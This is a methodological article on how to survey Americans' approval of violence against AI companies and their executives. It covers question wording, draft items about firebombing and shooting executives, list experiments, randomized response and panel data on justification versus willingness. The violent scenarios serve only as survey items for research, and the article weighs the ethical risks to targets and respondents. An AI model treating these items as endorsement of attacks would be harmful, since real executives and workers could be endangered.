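Kennedy calls the results preliminary, and they have weaknesses. The participants came from an opt-in panel and were deliberately balanced by party. With only fifteen people, the true share could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 4.9 percent even if the sample were random. The language model GPT-4.1 sorted the interviews. Kennedy read them all and got stable percentages from five runs, but the model could have made the same mistake in each run. In places, the counts in the text and tables differ by a few people.

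A bigger worry is that the interview itself may change people's answers. IDEA reports that answers became more polarized once people had clarified what they meant, which suggests that the conversation shaped their opinions. Someone who quickly clicked "sometimes justified" and then has to explain it to an interviewer may cite violence against Hitler because it is easy to defend. In that case, the interview records what they are prepared to argue for, which may not be what they had in mind when they clicked.

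Kennedy also reinterpreted only the answers that sounded favorable to violence, which could lower the estimate but not raise it. Some of the 364 people who said "never" may have been thinking of riots in general, and might have answered differently about a particular person they hate.

Cox (2021), in an older survey, *Support for Political Violence Among Americans is on the Rise*, describes going back to a random subset of people who had endorsed the use of force and asking them to explain in their own words. Most still endorsed it, but nearly all of them described it as defensive and a last resort, which is also what Kennedy heard. The two seem to contradict each other because Cox counted a conditional yes as support for political violence, while Kennedy looked for people who would apply it to the United States today. Either is reasonable to measure, but a pollster who wants the second has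 to put the time and place in the question.

### Asking about the person each respondent fears most

Scott Clifford, Lucia Lopez and Lucas Lothamer published a measure in *Public Opinion Quarterly* that can identify people who oppose violence in principle but make an exception for one enemy. According to Good Authority's *Here’s new evidence on American support for political violence* (2026), respondents name the person they think is doing the most harm to America. They then rate ten acts against that person on a five-point scale from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". The acts include cursing in the person's face, sending threats, throwing a brick through a window, hitting the person with a car, and killing.

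In February 2024, 46 percent of respondents named Joe Biden and 46 percent named Trump. Few supported the most violent acts, but Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence. Many more support intimidation* (2025) reports that nearly 20 percent supported sharing the location of the person they named. About 30 percent gave the lowest possible answer for all ten acts. The other 70 percent include anyone who only somewhat opposed cursing at Trump, so not all of them support aggression.

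Clifford and his coauthors also varied the target in an experiment. Some respondents judged acts against an ordinary member of the other party, some against an unnamed leader of that party, and some against the person they considered most harmful. Respondents in the last group endorsed the acts much more often. So vague questions have another problem besides the one Kennedy raises. They can miss people who reject violence in the abstract but accept it against someone they think is ruining the country. Careless and insincere answers inflate this measure too, though less than they inflate some others, according to Good Authority.

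In its original form, the measure would provide little data about AI leaders. Biden and Trump made up 92 percent of the answers, so in a sample of 1,000, only 80 people would name anyone else. If a tenth of those named an AI executive, the researcher would have eight people to study. The measure would also miss anyone who named Trump but would be just as happy to see an AI executive attacked.

A researcher could instead ask which one person in the AI industry is doing the most harm, and accept "nobody" and "I can't name anyone" as answers. Then

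share who support killing the person they name = share who name someone × support among those people

If 30 percent of adults name someone and 4 percent of those support killing that person, then 1.2 percent of adults support killing the person they named. That figure is roughly a ceiling on support for killing any single executive, since a person who supports killing one of them would presumably support killing the one they consider worst. It doesn't measure support for killing Altman specifically, because people will name different executives. If more people named someone the following year, it would mean more people blame a particular AI leader, but tolerance for violence could stay flat.

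### The act and the victim

Survey questions should not use the phrase "political violence" at all, because people disagree about what it covers. *Democrats and Republicans disagree on what political violence even is* (Good Authority, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey that asked 2,000 adults which of six actions count as political violence. In both parties, 93 percent counted assaulting a politician, but 89 percent of Democrats and only 34 percent of Republicans counted using the military against civilians. Republicans were more than twice as likely as Democrats to count occupying a space in protest. About six in ten Republicans and one in four Democrats counted celebrating a public figure's death. Two people who say they oppose all political violence against AI companies may therefore be objecting to different acts, such as firebombings and sit-ins.

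Defining violence for respondents helps a little. In the survey behind *Approval of the National Rifle Association and political violence*, "force or violence" meant physical force strong enough that it could cause pain or injury to a person. That rules out sit-ins, but it also leaves out the sabotage of an empty data center and puts a punch in the same category as a bomb. The researchers then asked separately about willingness to damage property, threaten, injure and kill, which is better than relying on one broad term.

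A decent argument for keeping vague questions is that a pollster who rewords them loses the trend. Good Morning America notes that PRRI put its statement about "true American patriots" to the public in eight surveys from March 2021, with agreement rising from 15 percent to 23 percent. General questions also pick up attitudes toward acts that nobody thought to list. The sensible compromise is to ask about named acts first and put one old general item at the end, where it can't influence the other answers. The Skeptic Research Center found that 49 percent of Gen Z liberals agreed that "Violence is often necessary to create social change", but that kind of item would be a poor choice because even a pacifist could agree with it as a claim about history.

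The best model for a list of named acts is a survey about abortion politics. In *If Abortions Aren't Safe, Neither Are You*, Kertzer, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans in July 2023 how acceptable 19 tactics were, from holding protest signs to firebombing a clinic. They found three sets of tactics whose ratings rose and fell together: conventional protest, targeted harassment such as publishing someone's private details, and disruptive or violent acts. Average approval was roughly 40 points lower for harassment than for conventional protest, and roughly 50 points lower for violence.

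Abou‐Ismail, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Support for Collective Violence*, surveyed 3,758 people in Lebanon, Turkey and the Syrian diaspora and got a result that seems to conflict with that of Kertzer and colleagues. Answers grouped by target rather than severity. People who justified one kind of attack on the other group's leaders tended to justify other kinds as well, while attacks on its ordinary members formed a separate set. The results may differ because Abou-Ismail and colleagues asked only about hostile acts, whereas Kertzer and colleagues included lawful protest. The violent items in Kertzer and colleagues' study also formed a single set, with vandalism alongside physical attacks. Perhaps people first separate protest from aggression, and then care about who the target is.

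If that carries over from sectarian conflict to American views of AI, which nobody has tested, a survey has to vary the victim as well as the act. Some people might excuse an attack on a chief executive but not on an engineer or a security guard. The grouping means only that people who are more lenient about vandalism also tend to be more lenient about murder. It doesn't show that the two are equally acceptable, so the survey still has to report the share of people who accept each one separately.

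### Motive, time and place

If a question doesn't state the attacker's motive, respondents will imagine different ones. One will picture an attacker who fears extinction, another someone who lost a job, and a third a neighbor of a noisy data center. Stating a motive makes the answers comparable, but it can also make the attack seem justified. "To stop AI from killing everyone" implies both that AI would kill everyone and that the attack would prevent it. "Because they believe AI companies are harming people" attributes the belief to the attacker, so respondents can answer without sharing it.

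Questions written for party politics don't transfer well to violence against AI companies and their leaders. A common one asks how justified violence by the respondent's own party is, but no party corresponds to opposition to AI. The Carnegie Endowment lists fear of AI among the reasons for violence that are "not clearly left or right".

It is harder to judge how much it matters whether respondents share the attacker's cause. Kertzer and colleagues told some respondents that the activists were pro-choice and others that they were pro-life. People rated conventional protest about 17 points higher when their own side was doing it, but violent acts only 4 points higher. Their model implies that this doubles the average rating for violent acts, from about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the other side commits them to about 0.08 when the respondent's own side does. The researchers conclude that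 the bias almost disappears for violence, but a gap of 4 points is large for such a rare attitude, so a survey about AI should state the attacker's motive and test at least one alternative.

Time and place are the easiest details to specify. Adding "in the United States, this year" would have made it clear to Kennedy's respondents that the question excluded the American Revolution. But it would also have excluded sincere opinions about the future, and 33 of the 73 had mentioned some future situation. Those opinions may matter most with AI, because a person may reject violence now but accept it if a company were about to build something they thought would kill their children. Opinions like these need a separate question that states the condition, because mixing the two answers would make both useless.

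Researchers also have to decide whether to ask about a real attack or an invented one. A real attack has consequences, and respondents can't dismiss it as a thought experiment. According to Good Authority, the Polarization Research Lab found support for partisan murder at around 3 percent in the weeks before Kirk's killing and 1 percent in the weeks after. This fits the idea that real violence makes people less likely to support it, although a change of two points could have other causes. But some respondents know a lot about a real attack and others have never heard of it, and court hearings keep adding facts. An invented attack lets the researcher control the victim, the damage and the motive, and it is the only way to ask the same question about a killing and a broken window. A survey should use both, and describe the real attack in a sentence or two so that everybody judges the same facts.

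### Answers and their order

Agree-or-disagree statements are easy to write and compare with older polls, but some respondents agree with everything. Kennedy points out that these bogus respondents would have chosen the more violent answer on both YouGov questions, and recommends reversing the direction of the questions. It is safer to offer both sides equally, as in "justified or not justified", and to swap which comes first for half the sample.

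More answer options give more information if the pollster publishes the results for each one. In the survey Cox describes, nearly one in three people agreed that violent action is appropriate if leaders won't protect the country, but only 9 percent completely agreed. A yes-or-no question would have hidden that difference. But on a seven-point scale with labels only at the ends, people have to guess what a 3 means. Four labeled points are a good compromise: definitely justified, probably justified, probably not justified, definitely not justified. A middle option would attract people who haven't thought about the question, for whom "don't know" is a better answer.

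Some researchers leave out "don't know" because it lets people avoid an embarrassing answer. But leaving it out can substantially inflate estimates of rare attitudes. In Kennedy's sample, 65 people were unsure or preferred not to say. If the survey had forced them to choose and half had picked "sometimes justified", the result would have risen from 14.5 to 21 percent without any change in people's attitudes. An unusually large number of "don't know" answers about a murder would also be worth reporting.

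Question order matters because each question changes the mood in which people read the next. Asking about AI companies first lets respondents express their contempt before they reach the questions about violence, but it might also make them angrier. Kertzer and colleagues dealt with the same dilemma by putting the abortion questions first for a random half of the sample and showing the tactics in random order. *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* asked first about violence in non-political situations, as a comparison. That is a good idea, although answering "not justified" several times in a row may lead people to repeat the answer out of habit.

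### Draft questions for AI targets

A short set of questions could put these choices together. Every question except the last two uses the four labeled answers plus "don't know".

1. "Suppose that someone in the United States, this year, throws a firebomb at the house of the head of an AI company while people are asleep inside. They do it because they believe the company is harming people. Would that be morally justified, or not justified?"
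2. "Here are some other things a person might do this year because they believe AI companies are harming people. Would each be morally justified, or not justified?"
   - Hold a peaceful, legal protest outside an AI company's office.
   - Block the entrance so that staff can't get in.
   - Post an AI executive's home address online and urge people to go there.
   - Wreck equipment at a data center building site at night, when nobody is there.
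   - Threaten to injure an AI executive.
   - Shoot and kill an AI executive.
   - Shoot and kill an engineer who works for an AI company.
3. "In April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the home of the head of an AI company. It set fire to a gate and hurt nobody. Was throwing it morally justified, or not justified?"
4. "Think again about someone who throws a firebomb at a house while people are asleep inside. If that person is an adult of sound mind, should they face criminal charges?" (Yes, no, don't know.)
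5. "What were you picturing when you answered the first question?" (Open answer.)

The second question and the firebomb item in the first together form a severity ladder, a set of questions about acts ordered from lawful protest to murder. The order is for the analysis, and respondents should see the items shuffled. The order is partly a judgment call, since a threat to a person could reasonably go above or below sabotage.

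The ladder includes lawful protest to give people who are furious at AI companies an act they can endorse, and to help detect careless answers. Hardly anyone sincerely believes that killing an executive is justified but legal protest isn't. Someone clicking at random among the four labeled points gives that combination a quarter of the time (½ × ½). So if 2 percent of the sample gives it, about 8 percent is probably answering at random, which adds about 4 points to the apparent support for killing. The check doesn't catch people who answer "justified" to everything.

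The first question also provides the comparison items. Random groups of respondents get versions that differ by a few words:

| Version | Victim | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| A | Head of an AI company | Believes the company is harming people |
| B | Head of a health insurance company | Believes the company is harming people |
| C | Head of a supermarket chain | Believes the company is harming people |
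| D | Head of an AI company | A private quarrel over money |

If 4 percent of respondents call the attack justified in A and 1 percent do in C, something about AI companies makes the attack seem more acceptable. If both figures are 4 percent, those respondents would excuse an attack on any boss, or they weren't reading the question. Many Americans already resent health insurers, so comparing A with B shows whether AI executives are in the same position. D tests whether the motive matters. If the private quarrel gets as many "justified" answers as the protest against harm, the result shouldn't be reported as support for violence over AI.

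Comparisons also withstand careless answers much better than single percentages do. Random answers raise every version by about the same amount, so they mostly cancel out:

measured difference = attentive share × true difference

Suppose a tenth of each group answers at random, with an even chance of choosing an answer on the "justified" side. True shares of 2 percent for A and 1 percent for C would appear as 6.8 and 5.9 percent. Both figures are far too high, but the difference between them is 0.9 points, close to the true difference of 1. Comparing versions this way requires a large sample. With 4,000 respondents, each version gets 1,000, and the margin of error on a difference between 3 and 4 percent is about 1.6 points. A survey of that size could detect a doubling from 3 to 6 percent but not a rise of one point.

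The third question measures the justification share for the real attack. The ladder could influence the answer, so half of the sample should get this question first. The question leaves out who threw the firebomb and what he intended, because a court has yet to decide that.

The fourth question separates people who would let the attacker go free from those who call the act justified but still want the law to apply. It describes the attacker as being of sound mind because otherwise people who only pity a sick attacker would say no. Answers will probably depend on how serious the act is. Dolan (2026), in *Voters from both parties largely agree on how to punish acts*, reports that severity affects the punishments Americans choose more than the attacker's politics do. In the sentencing experiment by Westwood and colleagues, few attentive people picked the lightest penalty for arson. Someone who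 chooses "definitely justified" and "no charges" expresses much stronger tolerance than someone who chooses "probably justified" and "yes", so the researcher should report the two groups separately.

The survey should ask everyone the last question, including people who said "not justified", to avoid the one-sidedness of Kennedy's analysis. It comes at the end so that explaining an answer can't change a respondent's other answers.

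### Repairing a bad question

Two weeks before the study of 502 people, Kennedy had tested a more notorious item, "The use of force is justified to remove President Trump from office." The Chicago Project on Security and Threats had reported that 40 percent of Democrats agreed with it. In Kennedy's sample of 520 people, about 33 percent of Democrats agreed, but 57 percent of those who agreed were thinking of legal means such as impeachment or the 25th Amendment. Only 17 people, about 8 percent of the Democrats, seemed to mean violence in response to what Trump had already done, and one of them said they couldn't justify killing him. Republicans misread their question in much the same way. About 29 percent agreed with using the military to stop protests against Trump's agenda, but only four people had peaceful protests in mind.

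An AI version of the question about force might read, "Do you agree or disagree that the use of force is justified to stop AI executives who are putting humanity at risk?" This wording needs five changes to be usable.

1. *Name the act.* "Force" could mean a court order, a police raid or a bomb. "Do you agree or disagree that it is justified to throw a firebomb at the homes of AI executives who are putting humanity at risk?"
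2. *Remove the verdict on the victim.* The question now asks people to judge someone it has already convicted, and a respondent who thinks no executive is endangering humanity can't answer it. In a survey by the civil rights group SPLC, almost one person in four endorsed the assassination of "a politician who is harming our country or democracy", and nobody can tell how many would have done so without the last seven words. "Do you agree or disagree that it is justified to throw a firebomb at the home of the head of an AI company?"
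3. *Add the time, the place and the motive.* The motive returns as the attacker's belief. "Suppose that someone in the United States, this year, throws a firebomb at the home of the head of an AI company because they believe it is putting humanity at risk. Do you agree or disagree that this is justified?"
4. *Say who is in danger.* Without this, some people will judge an empty house. After "AI company", add "while people are asleep inside".
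5. *Replace "agree or disagree".* End with "Would that be morally justified, or not justified?" and offer the four labeled answers and "don't know".

The rewritten question is more than twice as long as the original, and some people will skim it. It also covers a single act, so it doesn't measure tolerance for sabotage or threats. Before using it, the researcher should test it on twenty or thirty people, ask them what they pictured, and change the wording if several of them pictured something other than the intended act.

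### Naming living people

The draft questions never name Altman, although naming him would make them more precise. When asked about "the head of an AI company", one respondent may think of Altman, another of Elon Musk and a third of a generic executive. It is also hard to ask about the April attack without informed respondents knowing whose house it was.

But naming a real person in a question can also make the answers harder to interpret. The Soufan Center (2026) calls Altman "the personification of AI's rapid integration across society", so answers about him will mix feelings about the man, his company and AI. Many other respondents won't know who he is.

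The ethical objection to naming a real person is more serious. The person named has not agreed to take part, gains little from the research, and bears whatever risk there is. The survey asks thousands of strangers to consider whether someone should kill him. The result is a sentence such as "4 percent of Americans say killing Sam Altman would be justified", which will circulate without its margin of error. A questionnaire that asks about murdering a series of executives by name would also look uncomfortably like the list that police allegedly took from the man accused of attacking Altman's home.

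No evidence so far shows that a survey question has led to an attack, and pollsters have asked about killing Trump and Musk by name. But presidents are arguably a different case, because threats against them are a matter of public concern and they have extensive protection, unlike the head of safety at a small AI company or a county commissioner who voted for a data center.

So questions should by default refer to a role rather than a named person, as long as the description is neutral. The researcher can recover some of the lost precision by asking afterwards, "Did you have a particular person in mind?" and recording only yes or no. Using a real name is defensible when the research is about that person, for instance to help plan their security, and they have agreed to it. Even then, it may be better not to publish the percentages.

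The "most harmful actor" measure is a compromise in which respondents supply a name themselves instead of being shown one. The data will still contain the names of people whom some respondents want dead, so the researcher should replace them with categories such as "AI executive" as early as possible and delete the originals.

Respondents also need protection. Abou-Ismail and colleagues kept answers anonymous, made every question optional, let people withdraw at any time and ended with a list of organizations that offer psychological support. They asked only about violence by other people, reasoning that respondents can discuss this more candidly than their own intentions, and the draft questions above do the same. Somebody might still describe an actual plan in an open answer, so the researcher has to decide before the survey starts who will read those answers, how quickly, and when to call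 the police. The researcher also has to tell respondents about that limit on confidentiality before they type anything.

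## Testing whether people hide their approval

A respondent who has just read that the researcher may call the police has a reason to deny approving of a firebombing. Shame gives others a reason to do the same. Careless answers raise estimates of tolerance for violence, while concealment lowers them:

share who admit approval = true share × (1 − share of approvers who deny it)

If 3 percent of respondents admit that they approve, the true share is 4.3 percent if 30 percent of approvers deny it, and 10 percent if 70 percent do. Those denial rates are plausible, since an older review found that between 30 and 70 percent of clinically confirmed drug users underreport their drug use. However, Westwood and colleagues found that a social desirability scale did not explain the low support in their experiments on political violence.

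### Who would hide it, and from whom

The drug figures come from *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), which argues that people misreport a sensitive opinion only when four conditions hold. They have some person or organization in mind, they think it could learn their answer, they think it prefers a particular answer, and they expect bad consequences if they give a different one.

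All four conditions could hold in a survey about attacks on AI executives. A software engineer may worry about their employer, and someone who has posted jokes about the April attack may worry about the FBI. An AI interviewer like the one Kennedy used would be a poor choice because people who distrust AI companies may suspect that those companies can read the conversation. But an anonymous member of an online panel, answering alone at home, may not expect anyone to connect the answer to them. In that case the second condition fails and a direct question should work.

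In some online circles, approving of the attack earns likes, and people who think it was wrong may keep quiet. Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, simulated surveys in which one group hides a view and another falsely claims it. The two errors partly cancel, so a topic can seem not to be sensitive when it is sensitive for everyone. If 40 of 1,000 people approve of an attack, but 20 of them deny it and 20 others falsely claim to approve, a direct question still gives the correct figure of 4 percent.

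### List experiments

In a list experiment, people report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. Here is an invented example about AI.

1. The researcher randomly divides 2,000 people into two equal groups.
2. The first group reads four harmless statements: "I used a chatbot this week", "I avoid AI whenever I can", "I have written to a politician about AI" and "I enjoy films about robots".
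3. The second group reads the same four and a fifth: "It would be morally justified to throw a firebomb at the home of the head of an AI company."
4. Everyone reports a number and nothing else.
5. The researcher subtracts the first group's average from the second group's. If the averages are 1.72 and 1.75, the estimate is 0.03, or 3 percent.

The subtraction works because the lists were assigned at random. On average, both groups should agree with equally many harmless statements, so the 30 extra agreements per 1,000 people must come from the fifth statement. The privacy isn't perfect, because anyone who answers "five" has admitted to approving of the firebomb. To make that answer rare, the list includes both using chatbots and avoiding AI, which few people will claim together.

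The price of this privacy is noise. People differ in how many harmless statements they accept, and those differences swamp a rare opinion. The standard error, which is about half the usual margin of error, shows how much. If the variance of the reported numbers is 0.8 in each group, then

standard error = √(0.8/1,000 + 0.8/1,000) = 0.04

With 2,000 people, the standard error is 4 percentage points. An estimate of 3 percent would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about −5 to 11 percent, so the researcher couldn't distinguish it from zero. Cutting the standard error to 1 point would take 16 times as many people, or 32,000.

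The invented variance is realistic, since Blair and colleagues found an average of 0.75 for the harmless items in past studies. They calculate that for an opinion held by half the population, a list experiment needs 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. The list experiment would need far more people for a rare opinion, about 220,000 at a true share of 3 percent, because direct questions measure rare opinions very precisely.

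Although a list experiment is noisier than a direct question, it can be more accurate when enough people hide their views. According to the corrections in *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, this should happen with a sample of 2,000 people once concealment exceeds 3.9 percentage points. With 1,000 people, the threshold is 5.6 points. But if only 3 percent of adults approve of a firebombing, concealment can't exceed 3 points even if all of them deny it. At ordinary sample sizes, a list experiment on such a rare view will therefore usually be less accurate than a direct question, even one that detects none of the people who approve.

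Researchers can reduce the noise with a double list experiment, in which everyone answers two lists and the firebomb statement appears in one of them, chosen at random. This roughly halves the variance, so a standard error of 1 point takes about 16,000 people. Researchers can also ask everyone directly and use the list only for those who don't admit to the view, which cut the variance by 12 to 50 percent in earlier applications. This second method assumes that nobody falsely claims to hold the view. Hatz and Randahl show that it overestimates the share of people who hold it when some do, which makes it a bad choice for a subject on which some people boast.

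### Dice, birthdays and disliked backers

Randomized response uses a chance device to hide each person's answer. For example, everyone privately rolls a die before answering whether the firebombing was justified. Those who roll a 1 must say yes, those who roll a 6 must say no, and the rest tell the truth. A yes then reveals little about the person who gives it, but the researcher knows how many the die should have produced:

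share saying yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × true share

If 3 percent of respondents approve of a firebombing, 18.7 percent will say yes. The method's weak point is that people who roll a 1 must say yes even if they disapprove. If one in ten of those who roll a 1 refuses, the estimate falls from 3 percent to 0.5 percent. *Response Error in a List Experiment* (Rinken et al.) warns that such instructions may confuse or even irritate participants.

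The crosswise model replaces the die with a fact the researcher doesn't know about each respondent, such as whether their mother was born in October, November or December. Respondents see that statement beside the sensitive one and choose between two answers, "both or neither are true" and "exactly one is true". Because about a quarter of mothers were born in those months, the researcher can use the overall split of answers to estimate the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. Neither answer is incriminating, so respondents aren't tempted to pick a safe one.

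The table compares the methods for a true share of 3 percent, assuming that everybody follows the instructions.

| Method | Standard error with 2,000 people | People needed for a standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Direct yes-or-no question | 0.4 points | 300 |
| Randomized response with a die | 1.3 points | 3,400 |
| Crosswise model with birth months | 2.0 points | 7,800 |
| Double list experiment | 2.8 points | 16,000 |
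| List experiment | 4.0 points | 32,000 |

Endorsement experiments avoid asking about the violence. The researcher asks everyone whether they support some policy, such as independent safety audits of AI companies, but first tells a random half of them that activists who defend the firebombing also support it. If support is lower in that half, people dislike those activists.

This protects respondents well, but it can't measure the share of people who approve of the attack. Suppose hearing about the activists raises support for audits by 20 points among people who approve of the firebombing and lowers it by 10 points among everyone else. Average support falls by 9.1 points if 3 percent approve and by 10 points if nobody does. With 1,000 people in each half, the standard error is about 2 points, so a researcher couldn't tell the two cases apart. The researcher also wouldn't know the sizes of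 the two effects in advance.

### How much people usually conceal

Blair and colleagues compared 264 published and unpublished list experiments with direct questions on the same subjects. Where researchers had expected people to hide something, direct questions gave estimates that were 3.5 points lower on average than the list experiments, according to the corrected figures. The gap was about 8 points for selling one's vote and for criticism of authoritarian governments, and close to zero for racial, religious and sexual prejudice. Li and Van den Noortgate (2022), in *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique*, found an average gap of 8.9 points across 246 comparisons. Schnell and Thomas, in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model*, found an average gap of 4.88 points for that model.

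Adding any of these averages to the results of a poll about AI executives would be a mistake, because the averages come mostly from studies of much more common opinions and behavior. Adding 3.5 points to 3 percent approval measured by direct questioning would also assume that more than half of all approvers lie.

What people hide also depends on what they would have to admit. In a Kenyan survey that Blair and colleagues reanalyzed, the list experiment and the direct question gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a politician, but the list experiment gave a clearly higher estimate of how many had let the money decide their vote. By analogy, this supports asking about other people's violence, as the draft questions do.

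The evidence on extreme views is thin. In *A New Version of the Item Count Technique for Asking Sensitive Questions*, Wolter (2019) used a variant of the list experiment to measure hostility toward refugees in Germany. He found up to three times as much hostility as direct questions did, but the difference was statistically significant for only one of four items. Researchers have also used indirect questions to study support for militant organizations, but in places where an armed group may punish people for answers it dislikes. Few Americans face that danger when they answer a survey.

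Some people may hide a view by not answering. *Silent Voices or More Than a Feeling* cites two US surveys in which 10 to 11 percent of participants declined to share their feelings about the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Some may have been hiding sympathy for the rioters, while others may have had no opinion. This group was several times larger than the share who typically support a specific murder, so a pollster who drops the "don't know" answers could be excluding most of the people who hide their approval.

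### Careless answers in disguise

Careless answers can inflate the approval figure from a list experiment, although reviewers usually treat a higher figure from an indirect method as more accurate. Someone who picks a number at random averages 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five, and the experiment counts the difference of 0.5 as half an approver. It counts someone who always picks the highest number as a whole approver. If 7 percent of people answer at random, a list experiment will show 3.5 percent approval of something nobody approves of, which is as large as the average gap Blair and colleagues found.

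Kuhn and Vivyan ran the best test in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*. They asked people in New Zealand and London whether they had voted in 2017, then looked them up in the official records.

| Share of people misclassified | New Zealand | London |
|---|---|---|
| Voters counted as nonvoters, direct question | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Voters counted as nonvoters, list experiment | 7.5% | 7.9% |
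| Nonvoters counted as voters, direct question | 29% | 27% |
| Nonvoters counted as voters, list experiment | 39% | 43% |

More than a quarter of nonvoters said they had voted when asked directly, even though they answered by mail or online with no interviewer present. The list experiments showed no sign of reducing these false denials, and the apparent increase could be due to chance. They also wrongly counted 7 or 8 percent of voters as nonvoters, an error that would ruin an estimate of an opinion that 3 percent hold. Both experiments had passed the standard checks for faulty lists, so without the voting records, their higher estimates of nonvoting would have looked like a success.

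Wolter and Diekmann evaluated list experiments more favorably in *False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research*. In online surveys in Germany and Switzerland, they asked about things that almost nobody there has experienced, such as Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The list experiment estimates averaged close to zero, as they should. But each list went to only about 740 to 900 people, so a false increase of 5 percentage points could easily have gone undetected in a single estimate. The crosswise model did worse, with estimates of up to 15 percent.

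Random answers pull crosswise estimates toward 50 percent. Atsusaka and Stevenson (2020), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, cite studies in which 12 to 30 percent of people answered crosswise questions at random. At those rates, a true share of 3 percent would appear as 9 to 17 percent. They propose adding a crosswise question whose true share is known. If a question about an impossible experience gives 6 percent instead of zero, about 12 percent of people are answering at random, and the researcher can correct the violence estimate. The correction assumes that people are equally careless on both questions.

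A person who answers a direct yes-or-no question at random distorts the estimate just as much as one who answers an indirect question at random. But the instructions for indirect methods are harder to follow, so more people give up on them. Atsusaka and Stevenson also cite a validation study in which randomized response came closest to the truth, ahead of list and endorsement experiments. But that study concerned votes on an abortion measure, where a few percent of false answers matter much less than in a survey about support for violence.

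### When an indirect method is worth its cost

For most surveys about attacks on AI companies, an anonymous self-completed questionnaire is the better choice because it removes the interviewer without adding noise. The researcher should store names and addresses separately from the answers and tell respondents so. Blair and colleagues describe a study of participation in riots that went further. Only a random code linked people to their answers, and the researcher could match it at her university.

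Researchers can test for concealment cheaply by giving a random half of the sample stronger anonymity, for example by collecting their answers without an account number. If 2 percent admit approval under ordinary conditions and 4 percent do with stronger anonymity, about 2,300 people in total are enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A standard list experiment would need more than 60,000 to detect the same 2 points of concealment. The anonymity test finds only approval that people will admit when given stronger anonymity, so it will miss people who distrust every promise a pollster makes.

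An indirect method makes sense when many people may be hiding their approval. If 10 percent of people admit they would excuse sabotage at an empty data center but 25 percent actually would, a list experiment with 2,000 people will probably detect the gap, which is nearly four times its standard error. Comparing groups is much harder. If 100 of the 2,000 belong to anti-AI forums, the standard error for that group is about 18 points, so a researcher who wants to know whether forum members exaggerate their approval while others hide it has to recruit many more forum members.

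The other good reason is safety, because asking respondents whether they have taken part in an attack could put them in legal danger if a court demanded the data. Blair and colleagues think that protecting participants may well justify the lost precision. In that case, a double list is better than a single one, and the researcher should use the same design to ask about an impossible experience to see how much approval careless answers alone would produce.

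## Relating stated approval to action

Even a survey that measured approval perfectly would not show how many people will attack someone. Far more people approve of violence than commit it, and approval can rise in a year when attacks fall. But approval could matter indirectly, for instance if sympathizers pay for an attacker's lawyers or refuse, as jurors, to convict him.

### The same Americans, asked every year

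The best US data on justification and willingness come from a team at the University of California, Davis. *Views of democracy and society and support for political violence* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 8,620 adults in May and June 2022. The team also surveyed additional gun owners, combat veterans, transgender people and Californians, for a total of 12,947 people, and has resurveyed the same people every year since. All belong to a probability panel run by the polling firm Ipsos, which gives free internet access to households without it.

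By 2025, 8,248 of the original 12,947 participants were still answering. Those who didn't respond to that year's invitation were on average seven years younger than those who did. Weighting can correct for this age difference, but not for the absence of 18- to 20-year-olds, because everyone in the survey was at least 21 by then.

As in the survey about the National Rifle Association, "force or violence" means physical force that could hurt a person. Respondents say whether it is never, sometimes, usually or always justified to advance an important political objective, first in general and then for specific objectives such as stopping police violence. The researchers count only "usually" and "always", because people who don't want to think may settle for "sometimes". They then ask anyone who answered at least "sometimes" for any specific objective how willing they would be to use violence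 themselves in a situation where they think it is justified.

Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, report these results from the latest wave:

| Answer in 2025 | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Violence usually or always justified for at least one of 20 objectives | 35.6% |
| Violence usually or always justified in general | 2.5% |
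| Very or completely willing to damage property | 2.7% |
| Very or completely willing to threaten or intimidate a person | 2.4% |
| Very or completely willing to injure a person | 1.8% |
| Very or completely willing to kill a person | 1.8% |

About 20 times as many people justify violence for some objective as say they are very willing to kill. The 35.6 percent figure counts anyone who justified violence for at least one objective, so the long list of objectives inflates it. Also counting answers of "sometimes" would raise it to more than three quarters of all adults.

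The willingness figures are suspiciously similar, since one would expect many more people to be willing to break a window than to kill. Someone clicking at random among the four answers would pick "very" or "completely" willing half the time, so random answers from fewer than 4 percent of the sample could account for everyone who seems very willing to kill. More people also said they were likely to shoot someone in the next few years (2.0 percent) than to threaten someone with a gun (1.5 percent), though some of them may have been picturing self-defense.

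The team tried to prevent careless answers in 2022 by asking first about seven nonpolitical situations. The first was self-defense, where 76 percent thought violence was usually or always justified, and the last was getting respect, where 86 percent thought it never was. Most people had therefore just answered "never" when they reached the political questions, and had to give a different answer to approve of political violence. This helps with people who repeat their last answer but not with those who click at random, and Wintemute and colleagues list inattentive answers among the survey's limitations.

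None of the 20 objectives concerns AI, and the list of possible victims includes no company executives. The closest category is elected local officials, like the councilman in Indianapolis. In 2025, 2.2 percent said they were very or completely willing to use violence against such an official, but applying that figure to data center disputes would be a guess.

### Justification rose and willingness didn't

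Wintemute, Crawford and colleagues (2025) report in *Trends in views of democracy and society and support for political violence* that 32.8 percent of respondents justified violence for at least one objective in 2022, 25.3 percent in 2023 and 26.2 percent in 2024. Those figures cover 17 objectives, while the 2025 figure of 35.6 percent covers 20. With the same 20 objectives, the 2024 figure was 32.3 percent, so the share rose 3.3 points from 2024 to 2025. The other six points of the apparent increase came from the longer list. In 2022 each respondent saw only 13 of the 17 objectives, so the fall from 2022 to 2023 was probably larger than these figures show.

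Willingness to damage property, threaten or injure didn't change between 2024 and 2025, and willingness to kill fell slightly. Republicans who support Trump's MAGA movement were more likely than strong Democrats to justify violence for at least one objective (52.2 percent compared with 32.1 percent), but the two groups did not differ measurably in willingness to commit any of these acts. Because so few people in either group were willing, a modest difference could have gone undetected.

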